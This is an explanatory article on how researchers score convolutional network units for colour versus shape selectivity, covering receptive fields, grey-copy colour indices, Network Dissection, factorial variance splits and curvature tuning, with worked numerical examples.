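# Measuring whether convolutional units respond to colour or to shape, and whether they keep that role during training

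## Convolutional units and what it means for one to respond to colour or shape

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through a stack of layers to produce an answer, most often the name of the object in the image. Each layer holds many filters, which are small grids of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. A *unit* is one filter applied at every position of the image. Many papers call it a neuron, and programmers call it a channel. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) examined VGG-M, a network whose five convolutional layers hold 1,888 units. It had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories.

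In a trained network, some units give their largest outputs for red things, others for vertical edges or dog faces. Naming a unit after the thing it responds to most assigns it a *role*. The name is based on a measurement of the unit's *selectivity*, which is how much its output depends on one property of the image, such as colour.

If every tomato in the training images is red and round, a network can learn to identify tomatoes by colour alone, even if the people who trained it intended it to use shape. Its accuracy stays high until it is shown a green tomato. An agent trained to seek out a goal object can also learn to rely on colour alone. Unit scores are partly of practical interest because they offer one way to look for this reliance inside the network before it causes errors.

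### From a filter to one number per image

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. A filter in the first layer therefore needs three grids of weights, one for each colour. The filter moves across the image, and at each position the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. The sums form the unit's *activation map*, and each number in the map is an *activation*. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero.

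*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a small example of a filter that detects vertical edges with only two weights, 1 and −1, side by side. The image has six rows and eight columns, with black pixels (0) in the middle four columns and white pixels (1) on both sides. Reading from left to right, the output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal, because the products cancel. If the image is turned on its side, every output is 0, because the filter compares only horizontal neighbours.

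The map in this example has 42 entries, and a real network can produce thousands per unit for each image. To compare images, researchers usually reduce the map to one number, either its maximum or its mean. With the negative entries set to zero, the maximum here is 1 and the mean is 6/42, or about 0.14. If the image were twice as wide with no further edges, the maximum would still be 1 but the mean would drop by about half. The maximum therefore shows whether the pattern occurs anywhere in the image, while the mean also depends on how much of the image the pattern fills. For example, a unit that responds to eyes can have a high maximum but a low mean because an eye may fill only a small part of the image, whereas a unit that responds to tweed can have a high value for both when the fabric fills most of the image.

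### One small filter, several possible roles

With three colour channels, the two-pixel filter has six weights. Their values determine whether it responds to a colour, to an edge, or to an edge between particular colours. The table shows the output of three versions of the filter for five patches, each two pixels wide.

| Weights (left pixel, right pixel) | all red | all white | white, black | red, green | red, black |
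|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: red (1, 1), green (−½, −½), blue (−½, −½) | 2 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Edge: (1, −1) in all three channels | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Coloured edge: red (1, −1), green (−1, 1), blue (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The edge filter does not respond to a border between red and green, because the increase in one colour channel cancels the decrease in the other. The coloured-edge filter responds to that border but not to one between black and white.

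Real first layers look similar but less tidy. In VGG-M, Rafegas and colleagues found oriented edges in different colours. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) sorted first-layer filters into single-colour filters, filters that contrast one colour with another, and striped edge filters. Those clean types appeared in a network they had trained to imitate another network, whose input comes from a camera that records only changes in brightness. Their ordinarily trained comparison network had noisier filters.

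In the last column of the table, a red pixel beside a black one produces an output of 1 from all three filters, so an experimenter who showed only that patch could not tell the filters apart. To call a unit a colour unit, one has to know both what excites it (its *selectivity*) and what can change without much effect on its output (its *invariance*). *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, prompts a language model to describe both what drives a neuron and which properties can vary without substantially reducing its activation.

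### Why shape needs depth

A single pixel's values give its colour, but shape depends on how pixels some distance apart relate to one another. A unit's *receptive field* is the region of the image that can affect one of its activations. For a first-layer unit in VGG-M, this region is only 7 pixels wide.

Receptive fields grow with depth because a filter in the second layer takes as its input the activation maps of the first, and each activation there already summarises a patch. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width for a simple stack of layers:

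r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

Here k is the width of each layer's filter and s is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at a time. Two layers of three-wide filters with a stride of 1 cover 5 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2, they cover 7. Strides multiply across layers, so the field widens quickly. In VGG-M, it is 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide in layers one to five. For the final features of ResNet-50, a deeper and widely used network, it is 483 pixels, wider than the 224-pixel images researchers commonly run it on.

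Units with wider receptive fields respond to more complicated patterns. The second layer of VGG-M has units that respond to textures, blobs, bars and curves, and later layers have units for faces, cars and flowers. A later filter does the same arithmetic as an early one, but its weights can combine features such as a curve at the top left and a straight edge below it.

The formula overstates how much of the image affects a unit. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that pixels near the centre of the field have far more influence than those at the edge, because many more paths connect them to the unit. In their analysis, influence falls off roughly as a bell curve. The width of the curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field grows in proportion to the number of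 layers. They also found that in some networks the effective field starts small and widens during training. They did not measure selectivity, but this finding suggests that a unit might respond little to outlines early in training and more later because most of an outline has little influence on it at first.

### Shape and texture

In ordinary speech, shape is the outline or form of a thing and texture is its surface pattern, but experiments need more precise definitions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, define texture as a pattern that keeps repeating within patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb. They define shape as geometry that does not repeat, with a global and a local part. For example, an iPod and a comic book have the same rectangular silhouette but can be distinguished by their local structures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues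 (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, distinguish shape from texture in a similar way, though they also count fine surface detail as texture. They define colour separately, as chromatic information independent of layout.

Whether a single unit detects texture or shape depends on how much position affects its response. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes two units from the same layer of VGG-19. The first, which the paper calls a texture detector, responds to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the position or orientation of the grid lines. The second, which it calls a shape detector, responds to a circular form in the lower half of its receptive field, even if the form is somewhat distorted, but not if it moves elsewhere. These units are at opposite ends of a spectrum, and many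 others fall between them.

It is hard to make images that cleanly separate colour, texture and shape. The best-known test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and records which of the two the network names. It originally found that networks trained on ImageNet classify by texture, a result that became very influential. Burgert and colleagues object that the "texture" in these images also included colour and pieces of contour. If so, a response to texture in such an image may partly be a response to colour. Their test removes one property at a time. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up local shape. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.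 They concede that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds blocky artefacts, so the comparison between the two figures is probably less clean than it looks.

### Responding, decoding and relying

What a unit responds to is a property of that unit. People often confuse it with what could be decoded from a whole layer, or with what the network's answer depends on.

To test whether a property such as colour can be read off a layer, a researcher freezes the network, records the layer's activations for many images, and trains a simple classifier to predict the object's colour from those activations. If the classifier succeeds on new images, colour is *decodable* from the layer. A layer can meet this test without any colour unit. Suppose one unit outputs the sum of red, green and blue, and another the sum of red and green. Neither is tuned to blue, but a simple classifier can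 subtract the second output from the first to get the exact amount of blue.

Decodability also does not mean that the network uses the information. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and tested AlexNet (an early and much-studied network) and ResNet-50 with random weights, before any training. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Shape was less decodable and texture least, but both were above chance. These networks had not yet learned any task for which they could use this information. The result also supports the point about pixels, that colour survives a random mixing of the channels better than shape does.

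The same mismatch appears in trained networks. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), AlexNet tends to classify mixed images by texture, but a classifier could recover shape from its convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) likewise reports that only some of the shape and texture features in a late layer of a face-identification network contribute to its decision.

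*Reliance* on a feature means that a network's answer depends on it, and the direct way to measure this is to remove the feature. When Rafegas and colleagues tested VGG-M on grey versions of ImageNet photographs, its error rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. For the ordinarily trained ResNet-34 of Kihara and colleagues, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. Burgert and colleagues found a much smaller loss, with their ResNet-50 keeping 92% of its accuracy. But they used only 16 broad categories and chose mostly images that a ResNet-50 had already classified with high confidence, so colour was less necessary. Networks for medical images depended more on colour. None of these tests identifies the units through which colour affects the answer.

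Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images whose labels could be predicted equally well from colour alone or shape alone. After training, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less accurately. In two of the layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training, which means that training had partly erased information about shape even though it was useful for predicting the label.

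### Checkpoints, epochs and random seeds

What a unit responds to can change during training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*, and a saved copy of the network at one moment is a *checkpoint*. Hermann and Lampinen trained for 90 epochs and analysed the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out images. Tracking how a unit changes requires keeping earlier checkpoints too and scoring the same unit in each.

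The *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, including the starting weights. Dive into Deep Learning trains the two-weight edge filter from random starting values to reproduce the correct output map, in four programming libraries. After ten rounds the weights are 1.04 and −0.93 in one version, 0.99 and −0.99 in another, and similar in the remaining two. The different starts led to nearly the same filter only because the exercise specified that filter's output. In a full network, training specifies only the final answer, so the fortieth unit in one run need not resemble the fortieth unit in the next.

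A label such as "colour unit" raises two questions. The first is whether the score is reliable, meaning that the unit would get the same role with other images, another formula, or the mean instead of the maximum. The second is whether the unit keeps that role from an early checkpoint to a late one and through *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished network on a new task. The second question depends on the first because a noisy score can make a stable unit appear to change its role.

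## Scores from the natural images that excite a unit most

An easy way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and look at the few that excite the unit most. This requires no specially designed images, and the photographs resemble those the network was trained on. If the top hundred are all red, the unit probably responds at least partly to red. Several research groups have turned this kind of judgement into a score, mostly for colour.

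### Averaging the top crops

Rafegas and colleagues begin by recording a unit's maximum activation for every photograph. Where the maximum occurs, they cut out the part of the photograph that lies inside the unit's receptive field. They keep the crops that reach at least 70% of the unit's highest activation, up to a limit of 100, and average them into a single picture, the *neuron feature*:

NF = (1/N) · (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + w_N·I_N), where w_j = a_j / a_max

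Here I_j is the j-th crop, a_j is the activation it produces, and a_max is the highest activation the unit reaches on any photograph. A crop that produces 80% of the maximum activation has a weight of 0.8.

Averaging the crops keeps what they have in common at the same position and blurs everything else. A pixel that is red in every crop stays red, but one that is red in half of them and cyan in the other half turns grey. Some neuron features are recognisable pictures of faces or flowers, while others are smears because the unit's top crops differ a lot from one another. Textures probably blur too, because the threads of a fabric, for example, fall in a different place in every crop.

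Rafegas and colleagues checked these averages, called neuron features, by feeding each one back into the network. Many units responded strongly to their own neuron feature. The match was poorer in layer two, partly because that layer has more texture units and more "dead" units, which no image activates. It worsened steadily from layer three to layer five. They suggest that deeper units respond to more varied inputs, so the average of many crops that excite a unit may not excite it.

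### The angle to the grey axis

The first colour index uses only the colours in the neuron feature. Each pixel becomes a point in an opponent colour space, which has one axis for intensity (from black through grey to white) and two for colour (red against green, and blue against yellow). Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then gives the main axis of the pixels, v. Pixels on which the crops agree count for more in this step, because each pixel's weight is the inverse of its standard deviation across the crops. The index is the angle between v and the intensity axis b, divided by 90 degrees:

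α = (1/90) · arccos( b·v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖) )

A neuron feature that varies only from dark to light has an angle of 0 degrees and scores 0. A feature whose pixels differ in colour but not in intensity has an angle of 90 degrees and scores 1. If colour and intensity vary equally, the angle is 45 degrees and the score is 0.5.

The score depends on which colours appear side by side as well as on how vivid they are. In the usual version of the opponent space, a rotation of the red, green and blue axes, a feature of pure red and pure green scores 1. A feature of red and black lies along a line 55 degrees from the intensity axis and scores 0.61, while one of red and white lies at 35 degrees and scores 0.39. In one analysis, Rafegas and colleagues count units as colour-selective if they score at least 0.40, so a unit that responds most to red things on white backgrounds could fall just below that threshold.

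In VGG-M, 50% of the units in layer one were colour-selective, compared with 40% in layer two and around 25% in the deeper layers. The hues these units responded to were concentrated along an axis from orange to cyan, and the colours of the ImageNet photographs have a similar distribution.

These units may help explain why the network's error nearly doubles on grey photographs, although that test cannot show which units are responsible. Even with five guesses per photograph, the network's error rises from 10.1% to 26.4%.

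### Comparing each crop with a grey copy

The angle describes the image formed by combining the crops, but it does not test whether the unit's response depends on the colour in that image. A unit that responds to the shape and seeds of strawberries, but not to their colour, will still get a high angle score because its top crops will contain red fruit and green leaves.

A second index, from the same research group, deals with this by converting the top crops to grey and running them through the network again. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, give the formula:

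CSI = 1 − (w′₁ + w′₂ + … + w′_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

The weights w are the relative activations for the colour crops, as before, and w′ are those for the grey copies. If a unit's three top crops have relative activations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in colour, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in grey, the sums are 2.7 and 0.9, so the index is 1 − 0.9/2.7, or 0.67. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to both versions and 1 for a unit that does not respond to the grey copies at all. The strawberry unit would now score close to 0.

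Even a unit that does not respond to colour will probably score slightly above 0. The crops were chosen because their colour versions produced unusually high activations, so almost any change to a crop is likely to lower the activation a little. A score of 0.05 or 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that colour matters to a unit.

Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues computed the index for the last block of three kinds of network, each trained on four small datasets: two subsets of ImageNet, one set of birds and one of flowers. To save work, they scored one position near the centre of each unit's activation map. The score there differed from the average over the map by 0.07. The spread of scores changed with the dataset but was similar across all three kinds of network. The number of colour units in a network therefore seems to depend more on its training images than on its design.

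Both indices depend only on the top crops. Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, used a simpler score based on every image. They averaged a unit's activation over thousands of colour photographs, did the same for grey copies, and subtracted one average from the other. By this measure only 7.1% of the units in VGG-19 were colour-sensitive, with little difference between layers.

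That figure depends a good deal on the cut-off. Engilberge and colleagues called a unit colour-sensitive if the absolute value of its score exceeded two standard deviations of the scores in its layer. If the scores follow a bell curve around zero, this rule selects about 4.6% of the units in any layer, however much the layer depends on colour. Averaging over all images can also hide a colour-sensitive unit, because the effects cancel if red raises its activation and green lowers it by the same amount.

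### Changing the hue instead of removing it

Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on images recoloured with many different colours, not only grey. For each unit, they found which patches of the 1.2 million ImageNet training images excited it most and divided these patches into segments of similar colour, such as a bird and the foliage behind it. They then recoloured one segment at a time, varying its *hue* (the kind of colour, such as red, yellow or blue) and its *chroma* (the strength of the colour, from grey to vivid), while leaving the pattern of light and dark unchanged.

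This gives a tuning curve for each segment instead of a single score. Flachot's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, which includes the study, describes some units selective for up to three hues, each in its own part of the patch. Others responded to two different hues in the same segment, usually a colour and its opposite. Units of the second kind are a problem for the neuron feature. If half of a unit's top crops are orange in the middle and the other half blue, their average is greyish and the angle score is low, although the unit depends heavily on colour. Rafegas and colleagues say that differently coloured crops will produce a low score, and they intend this because their index measures selectivity for one particular colour.

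A wrong hue often lowered a unit's response more than grey did. Suppose a unit's activation falls from 1 to 0.7 when its crop turns grey and to 0.3 when the crop turns from orange to blue. The published index uses grey crops, so it gives this unit a score of 0.3, while the same formula with blue crops would give 0.7. The index is therefore closer to a measure of how much a unit's response falls without colour than of how much it falls with the wrong colour. The networks also recognised images less often when the hues were turned by about 90 degrees than when the images were grey.

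Flachot and Gegenfurtner also found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer, which seems to conflict with the decline that Rafegas and colleagues report for VGG-M. The two results may be compatible, because one study counts the units whose average crop is colourful and the other measures how strongly units react to recolouring. In both studies, the hues of the deeper units lay mostly along an axis from blue or cyan to orange.

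### Colour units in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million image-caption pairs to match text with images. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) applied the grey comparison to CLIP's image network, a variant of ResNet, using the 100 ImageNet patches that excited each unit most. The proportion of colour-selective units was slightly lower than in networks trained to recognise objects. The hues these units preferred closely matched the hues of ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965.

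That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a unit's hue comes from its neuron feature, which was an average of ImageNet patches, so some resemblance to ImageNet was likely from the start. A fairer test would take the patches from a collection with different colours. The results of Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues suggest that the hues of units are not simply copied from the photographs. In three of their datasets, the correlation between the hues of the pixels and the hues of the units was above 0.60, but for the flowers it was only 0.17 to 0.32. Most pixels in the flower pictures were yellow-green, largely from leaves in the background, while more of the units preferred the orange and yellow of the petals.

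Arias and colleagues also looked for units that respond to both a colour and its name. They had noticed that when CLIP was asked for the colour of the lettering in a picture of a colour word printed in a different colour, it gave the written word 81% of the time. So they made 495,000 pictures of colour words, in which the word, the lettering and the background always had three different colours, and collected the pictures that excited each unit most. Some units responded to the same colour whether it appeared as the word, the lettering or the background. These "multimodal" units were in shallow layers, whereas earlier studies had found such units only in deep layers, where they responded to complex concepts. A unit with a narrow receptive field probably can't detect a whole word, but it may respond to a letter or a stroke that is common in that word.

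### Network Dissection

All the scores so far measure how much each unit depends on one property, colour. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that instead finds which of a long list of labels fits a unit best. The labels come from Broden, a collection of images in which people or programs have marked what is where, mostly pixel by pixel. Broden has 1,197 labels in six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The colour labels are eleven common colour names, and a program assigned one to every pixel.

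The scoring has four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record all the activations of the unit, at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. For each label, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, over all the images, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.

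The result of the division is the *intersection over union*, or IoU. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, 3,000 pixels are labelled "red" and 300 pixels are in both groups, the IoU is 300/3,700, or 0.08. A unit counts as a detector for a label if its IoU with that label is above 0.04. If several labels pass, the unit gets the label with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

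An IoU threshold of 0.04 is lenient for rare labels but can be impossible to reach for common colours, so a missing colour label is poor evidence that a unit ignores colour. A unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels. If a colour covers 20% of all pixels, a unit whose marked pixels all have that colour reaches an IoU of only 0.5/20, or 0.025. No unit can therefore count as a detector of a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. The pixels are divided among eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of them, which allows a score of at most about 0.055.

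The method does pass one useful check. One of the networks that Bau and colleagues examined had learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs, so it had never received colour as input. They found almost no colour detectors in it.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reports the best-known counts of colour units from this work, for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. These counts do not depend on the threshold. People wrote a short description of each unit after looking at its top image patches, and a unit was counted only if other people accepted the description. The table shows the three largest groups and the units without an accepted description.

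| Layer | All units | Colour | Texture | Object | No accepted description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 39 |
| 2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 130 |
| 3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 137 |
| 4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 126 |
| 5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 62 |

Colour units make up 38% of the first layer and 5% of the last. The fall is steeper than in VGG-M, perhaps partly because each unit has only one description here. People would probably describe a unit that responds to red mushrooms as "mushroom", so it would count as an object unit even though it would also score high on a colour index. The meaning of "colour" also differs. Black is one of the eleven colour names in Broden, but a unit that responds to black things on white scores 0 on both colour indices.

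The six categories do not include shape, so a unit that responds to an outline can only get the name of something with that outline, or no name. In the fourth layer of the scene network, people described one unit as "horizontal lines", and the program labelled it "crosswalk". In another network, GoogLeNet, a unit responded to both jets and white ellipsoids. "White ellipsoid" is a good description of a role that combines colour and shape, but Broden has no label for it.

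### Does a low colour score mean shape?

A low index in the grey comparison shows that a unit can respond without colour. Arias and colleagues, explaining the comparison, write that a low index means only shape mattered to the unit. But a grey copy of a crop keeps the surface pattern, the brightness and the direction of the light as well as the object's outline, and any of these could be driving the response.

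Flachot examined the 96 first-layer units in each of 35 AlexNets and found two groups of roughly equal size, one responding mostly to colour and the other mostly to contrasts between light and dark. Units in the second group would get low colour scores, but they hardly respond to shape in the usual sense, because their receptive fields are only a few pixels wide, enough for an edge or a stripe.

The counts by Zhou and colleagues also support this. In the second layer of their AlexNet, 211 of the 256 units had no colour description. People described 53 of these as textures and only 22 as objects, but if all 211 were shape units, people should have described them as curves, corners or objects. For another 130, nobody produced a description that others accepted. Some of these may respond to shapes that are hard to put into words, and others may respond to mixtures of things that have no name.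 By the fifth layer, object units are by far the largest group, but an object unit is not necessarily a shape unit, because a dog is recognisable by its fur as well as its outline.

The inference is even weaker with the angle index, because a unit that responds to two opposite colours can score low while depending on both.

A unit with a high colour score can also respond to shape. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, found that colour and shape are closely linked in a network's deeper layers, which have units for faces, car wheels, or an object surrounded by blue sky. A unit of the last kind could lose most of its activation if either the sky turned grey or the object disappeared. Similarly, when Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues showed their networks one bird in several colours, the units with the highest colour scores produced the clearest silhouettes of the bird.

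Grey copies can even make a pure shape unit look like a colour unit. If a red berry and the green leaf behind it are equally bright, the berry's outline disappears from the grey copy along with the colour. A unit that responds to round outlines of any colour would then not respond to the grey copy, and would get a high colour score. Recolouring the berry blue, as Flachot and Gegenfurtner might have done, would keep the outline and reveal the mistake.

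The colour index has no counterpart for shape. Rafegas and colleagues name shape and texture as properties for which they still needed to define an index. Shape is harder to measure than colour because a computer can easily remove the colour from any photograph and leave most of the rest unchanged, but no equally simple operation removes an outline and keeps the colour, texture and brightness.

### What the top images leave out

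The hundred crops that excite a unit most come from less than 0.01% of the ImageNet photographs, so they are a very small sample of its responses. That may be reasonable for a deep unit, because its activation falls steeply after the first few images. Units in the early layers respond almost as strongly to a great many other images, so their top hundred are a rather arbitrary selection. Network Dissection uses more of the data, but it too discards the lower 99.5% of the activations. The rest of the network also receives the moderate activations, which can follow a different property from the strongest ones. For example, if a unit's highest activations all came from ripe tomatoes and its moderate ones came from round things of every colour, it would count as a unit for red on every score based on top crops.

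The other difficulty is that colour and object go together in photographs. Rafegas and colleagues measured this indirectly with a second index, for object class:

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

N is the number of top crops and M is the number of different classes they come from. The index is 1 if all the crops come from the same class and 0 if each comes from a different one. In layer five of VGG-M, more than half of the units scored above 0.6, meaning that the hundred top crops for each of these units came from fewer than about 40 of the 1,000 classes. If those classes are mostly red objects, such as ladybirds and fire engines, the neuron feature will be red whether or not the unit responds to colour.

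One of the layer-four units they single out responds to red mushrooms. Turning the image crops that excite it most grey would show how much of its activation depends on the red. Testing whether it would also respond to a red ball or a blue mushroom requires images of both, and ImageNet has few pictures of blue mushrooms.

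## Scores from images that vary colour and shape separately

In ImageNet, colour is linked to object. Few of its mushrooms are blue, for example. Researchers can break this link by drawing test images that show every shape in every colour, an arrangement statisticians call a *factorial design*. They can then divide a unit's activations into a part that follows colour, a part that follows shape and a part that depends on the combination. The drawback is that these images usually show single objects on an empty background, unlike the photographs the network learned from.

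### Splitting a unit's variance

The smallest image set that varies colour and shape separately has four images: a red circle, a red square, a green circle and a green square. Suppose a unit's activations for them are 10, 8, 2 and 0, with a mean of 5. The red images average 9 and the green ones 1, so colour moves the activation up or down from the mean by 4. The circles average 6 and the squares 4, so shape moves it by 1. Adding these effects to the mean reproduces every activation exactly, as in 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 for the red circle.

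Each effect's share of the unit's variance is its square, summed over the four images and divided by the total for both effects. Colour contributes 4 × 4² = 64 and shape 4 × 1² = 4, for a total of 68, so colour accounts for 94% of the variance and shape for 6%.

Another unit might respond with 10 to the red circle and 0 to the other three images. Its mean is 2.5, and the colour and shape effects are also 2.5 each. Their sum predicts 7.5 for the red circle, which is 2.5 too low, and the predictions for the other images are also off by 2.5. This error is the *interaction*, which measures how much the effect of colour depends on the shape. Colour, shape and interaction each contribute 4 × 2.5² = 25 to the total squared deviation of 75, or one third.

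| Unit | Red circle | Red square | Green circle | Green square | Colour | Shape | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly colour | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Red circles only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Red circles and green squares | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly colour, after subtracting 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 17% | 17% |

A colour score alone misdescribes the red-circle unit, which does not respond to a red square. If the unit's activation disappears when the red circle turns grey, the grey comparison gives it a score of 1, the same as for a unit that responds to anything red.

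The unit that responds to red circles and green squares illustrates the opposite mistake. Its colour share is zero, yet changing the colour of any of the four images switches it on or off. Unless the interaction is also small, a low colour share is not evidence that a unit is insensitive to colour.

The last row of the table takes the activations of the mostly-colour unit, subtracts 7 and replaces negative results with zero, as most networks do after each filter. This creates an interaction between colour and shape that is absent from the filter's sums. The same unit can therefore score differently before and after this step, so a researcher comparing two checkpoints should score both before it or both after it.

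The shares also depend on how many colours and shapes the design contains. With 12 colours and 50 shapes, a unit that responds to a single shape in a single colour no longer has equal shares for colour, shape and the interaction. Colour gets 2%, shape 8% and the interaction 90%, instead of one third each, because most of the 600 images share neither property with the preferred one. Shares from two studies are comparable only if both used similar sets of images.

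### Colour and form across a whole layer

In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) took 50 objects, such as a top hat and a necklace, and made images of each in 12 hues. One version of each object kept its inner detail and another was a flat silhouette. They ran the images through five networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a small network modelled on the primate visual system.

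They did not split the variance of each unit. Their measure describes a whole layer, in three steps:

1. For one object, record the activations of all units in the layer for each of the 12 colours, and correlate every two of these 12 patterns. The 66 correlations show which colours produce similar patterns. Taylor and Xu call this the object's *colour space*.
2. Correlate the colour spaces of two objects.
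3. Average the result over all 1,225 pairs of objects.

An average of 1 means that the colours relate to one another in the same way for every object, so the layer codes colour and form independently. A lower average means that colour and form interact in the layer's coding.

The average was above 0.98 in the first layer of all five networks. It stayed high in the early layers and fell significantly from the middle layers on. The silhouettes gave the same pattern, so the interaction occurs even without texture. However, the fall was larger for objects with inner detail in every network except GoogLeNet. As a check, Taylor and Xu shuffled the colour labels within each object in AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and the average dropped to almost exactly zero.

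The high starting value makes sense, because colour and form are still separate in the image's pixels. The later interaction comes mostly from training. In 100 copies of AlexNet and 100 of ResNet-50, all with random weights, the average fell only a little from the early to the late layers.

Taylor and Xu tested whether the interaction arises because networks learn the colour–object pairs common in photographs, such as yellow bananas. They used a ResNet-50 trained on *stylised* ImageNet, in which a computer has repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that colour no longer predicts the object. The average fell at least as steeply in this network as in the ordinary one. Learning to recognise objects therefore seems to produce the interaction even when there are no colour–object pairs to learn.

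It is also possible that deep layers keep only faint differences between colours, which any small disturbance could rearrange. The untrained networks are good evidence against this, because their colour spaces were the most similar even though their colour differences were the faintest.

The measure covers patterns over many units, so it does not show the role of any single unit. A layer can score close to 1 even if its units combine colour with form. Taylor and Xu give the example of a layer in which every unit for vertical red–green edges has a counterpart for vertical blue–yellow edges. Each of these units would show an interaction in its own variance split, but the layer as a whole would code colour in the same way for vertical and horizontal things. A low score in a late layer also does not show that the layer has units for red top hats, because each unit may respond to an irregular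 mixture of colours and forms. The study does suggest that the interaction share deserves the most attention in late layers, where a simple choice between "colour" and "shape" is most likely to fail.

### Tuning for the curve of an outline

A score based on shape names such as "circle" and "square" cannot show which part of an outline a unit responds to. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, measured this directly in AlexNet, using a method from studies of V4, a mid-level visual area in monkeys. Their 362 images showed 51 simple closed shapes in up to eight rotations, all white on black, so colour did not vary.

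Their model describes an outline as a list of points. Each point has a curvature c, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp corner, and an angle a, its direction from the centre of the shape. The predicted response to shape i is

R_i = k · max_j [ exp(−(c_ij − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_ij − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

The index j runs over the points of the outline, μ_c and μ_a are the unit's preferred curvature and angle, σ_c and σ_a are its tolerance for other values, and k sets the scale. Because of the maximum, only the best-matching point counts. For every unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values for each of the two preferences and two tolerances, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's activations.

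For example, the best fit for unit 113 in the second convolutional layer was a sharp corner pointing to the upper left, at 135 degrees, with a tolerance of 23 degrees. If the shape turns by 45 degrees, the predicted response to the corner falls to exp(−45²/(2 × 23²)), or 15% of its maximum. The predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the unit's actual activations.

The model fitted many units in the trained network well. In an untrained AlexNet, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the highest correlations in the trained network. Because a model with four adjustable preferences might fit almost anything, Pospisil and colleagues also shuffled each unit's activations among the 362 shapes. After shuffling, 99% of units had a correlation below 0.07.

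A good fit still does not establish that a unit responds to shape. Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes sideways and checked whether the unit still ranked them in the same order. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, unit 113 responded almost as strongly as before, at 87% of its maximum, but it preferred different shapes, and its activations no longer correlated with those at the centre. The photographs that excited it most contained lines running in one direction, which explains the change, because some of the white shapes happened to have such a line in the right spot.

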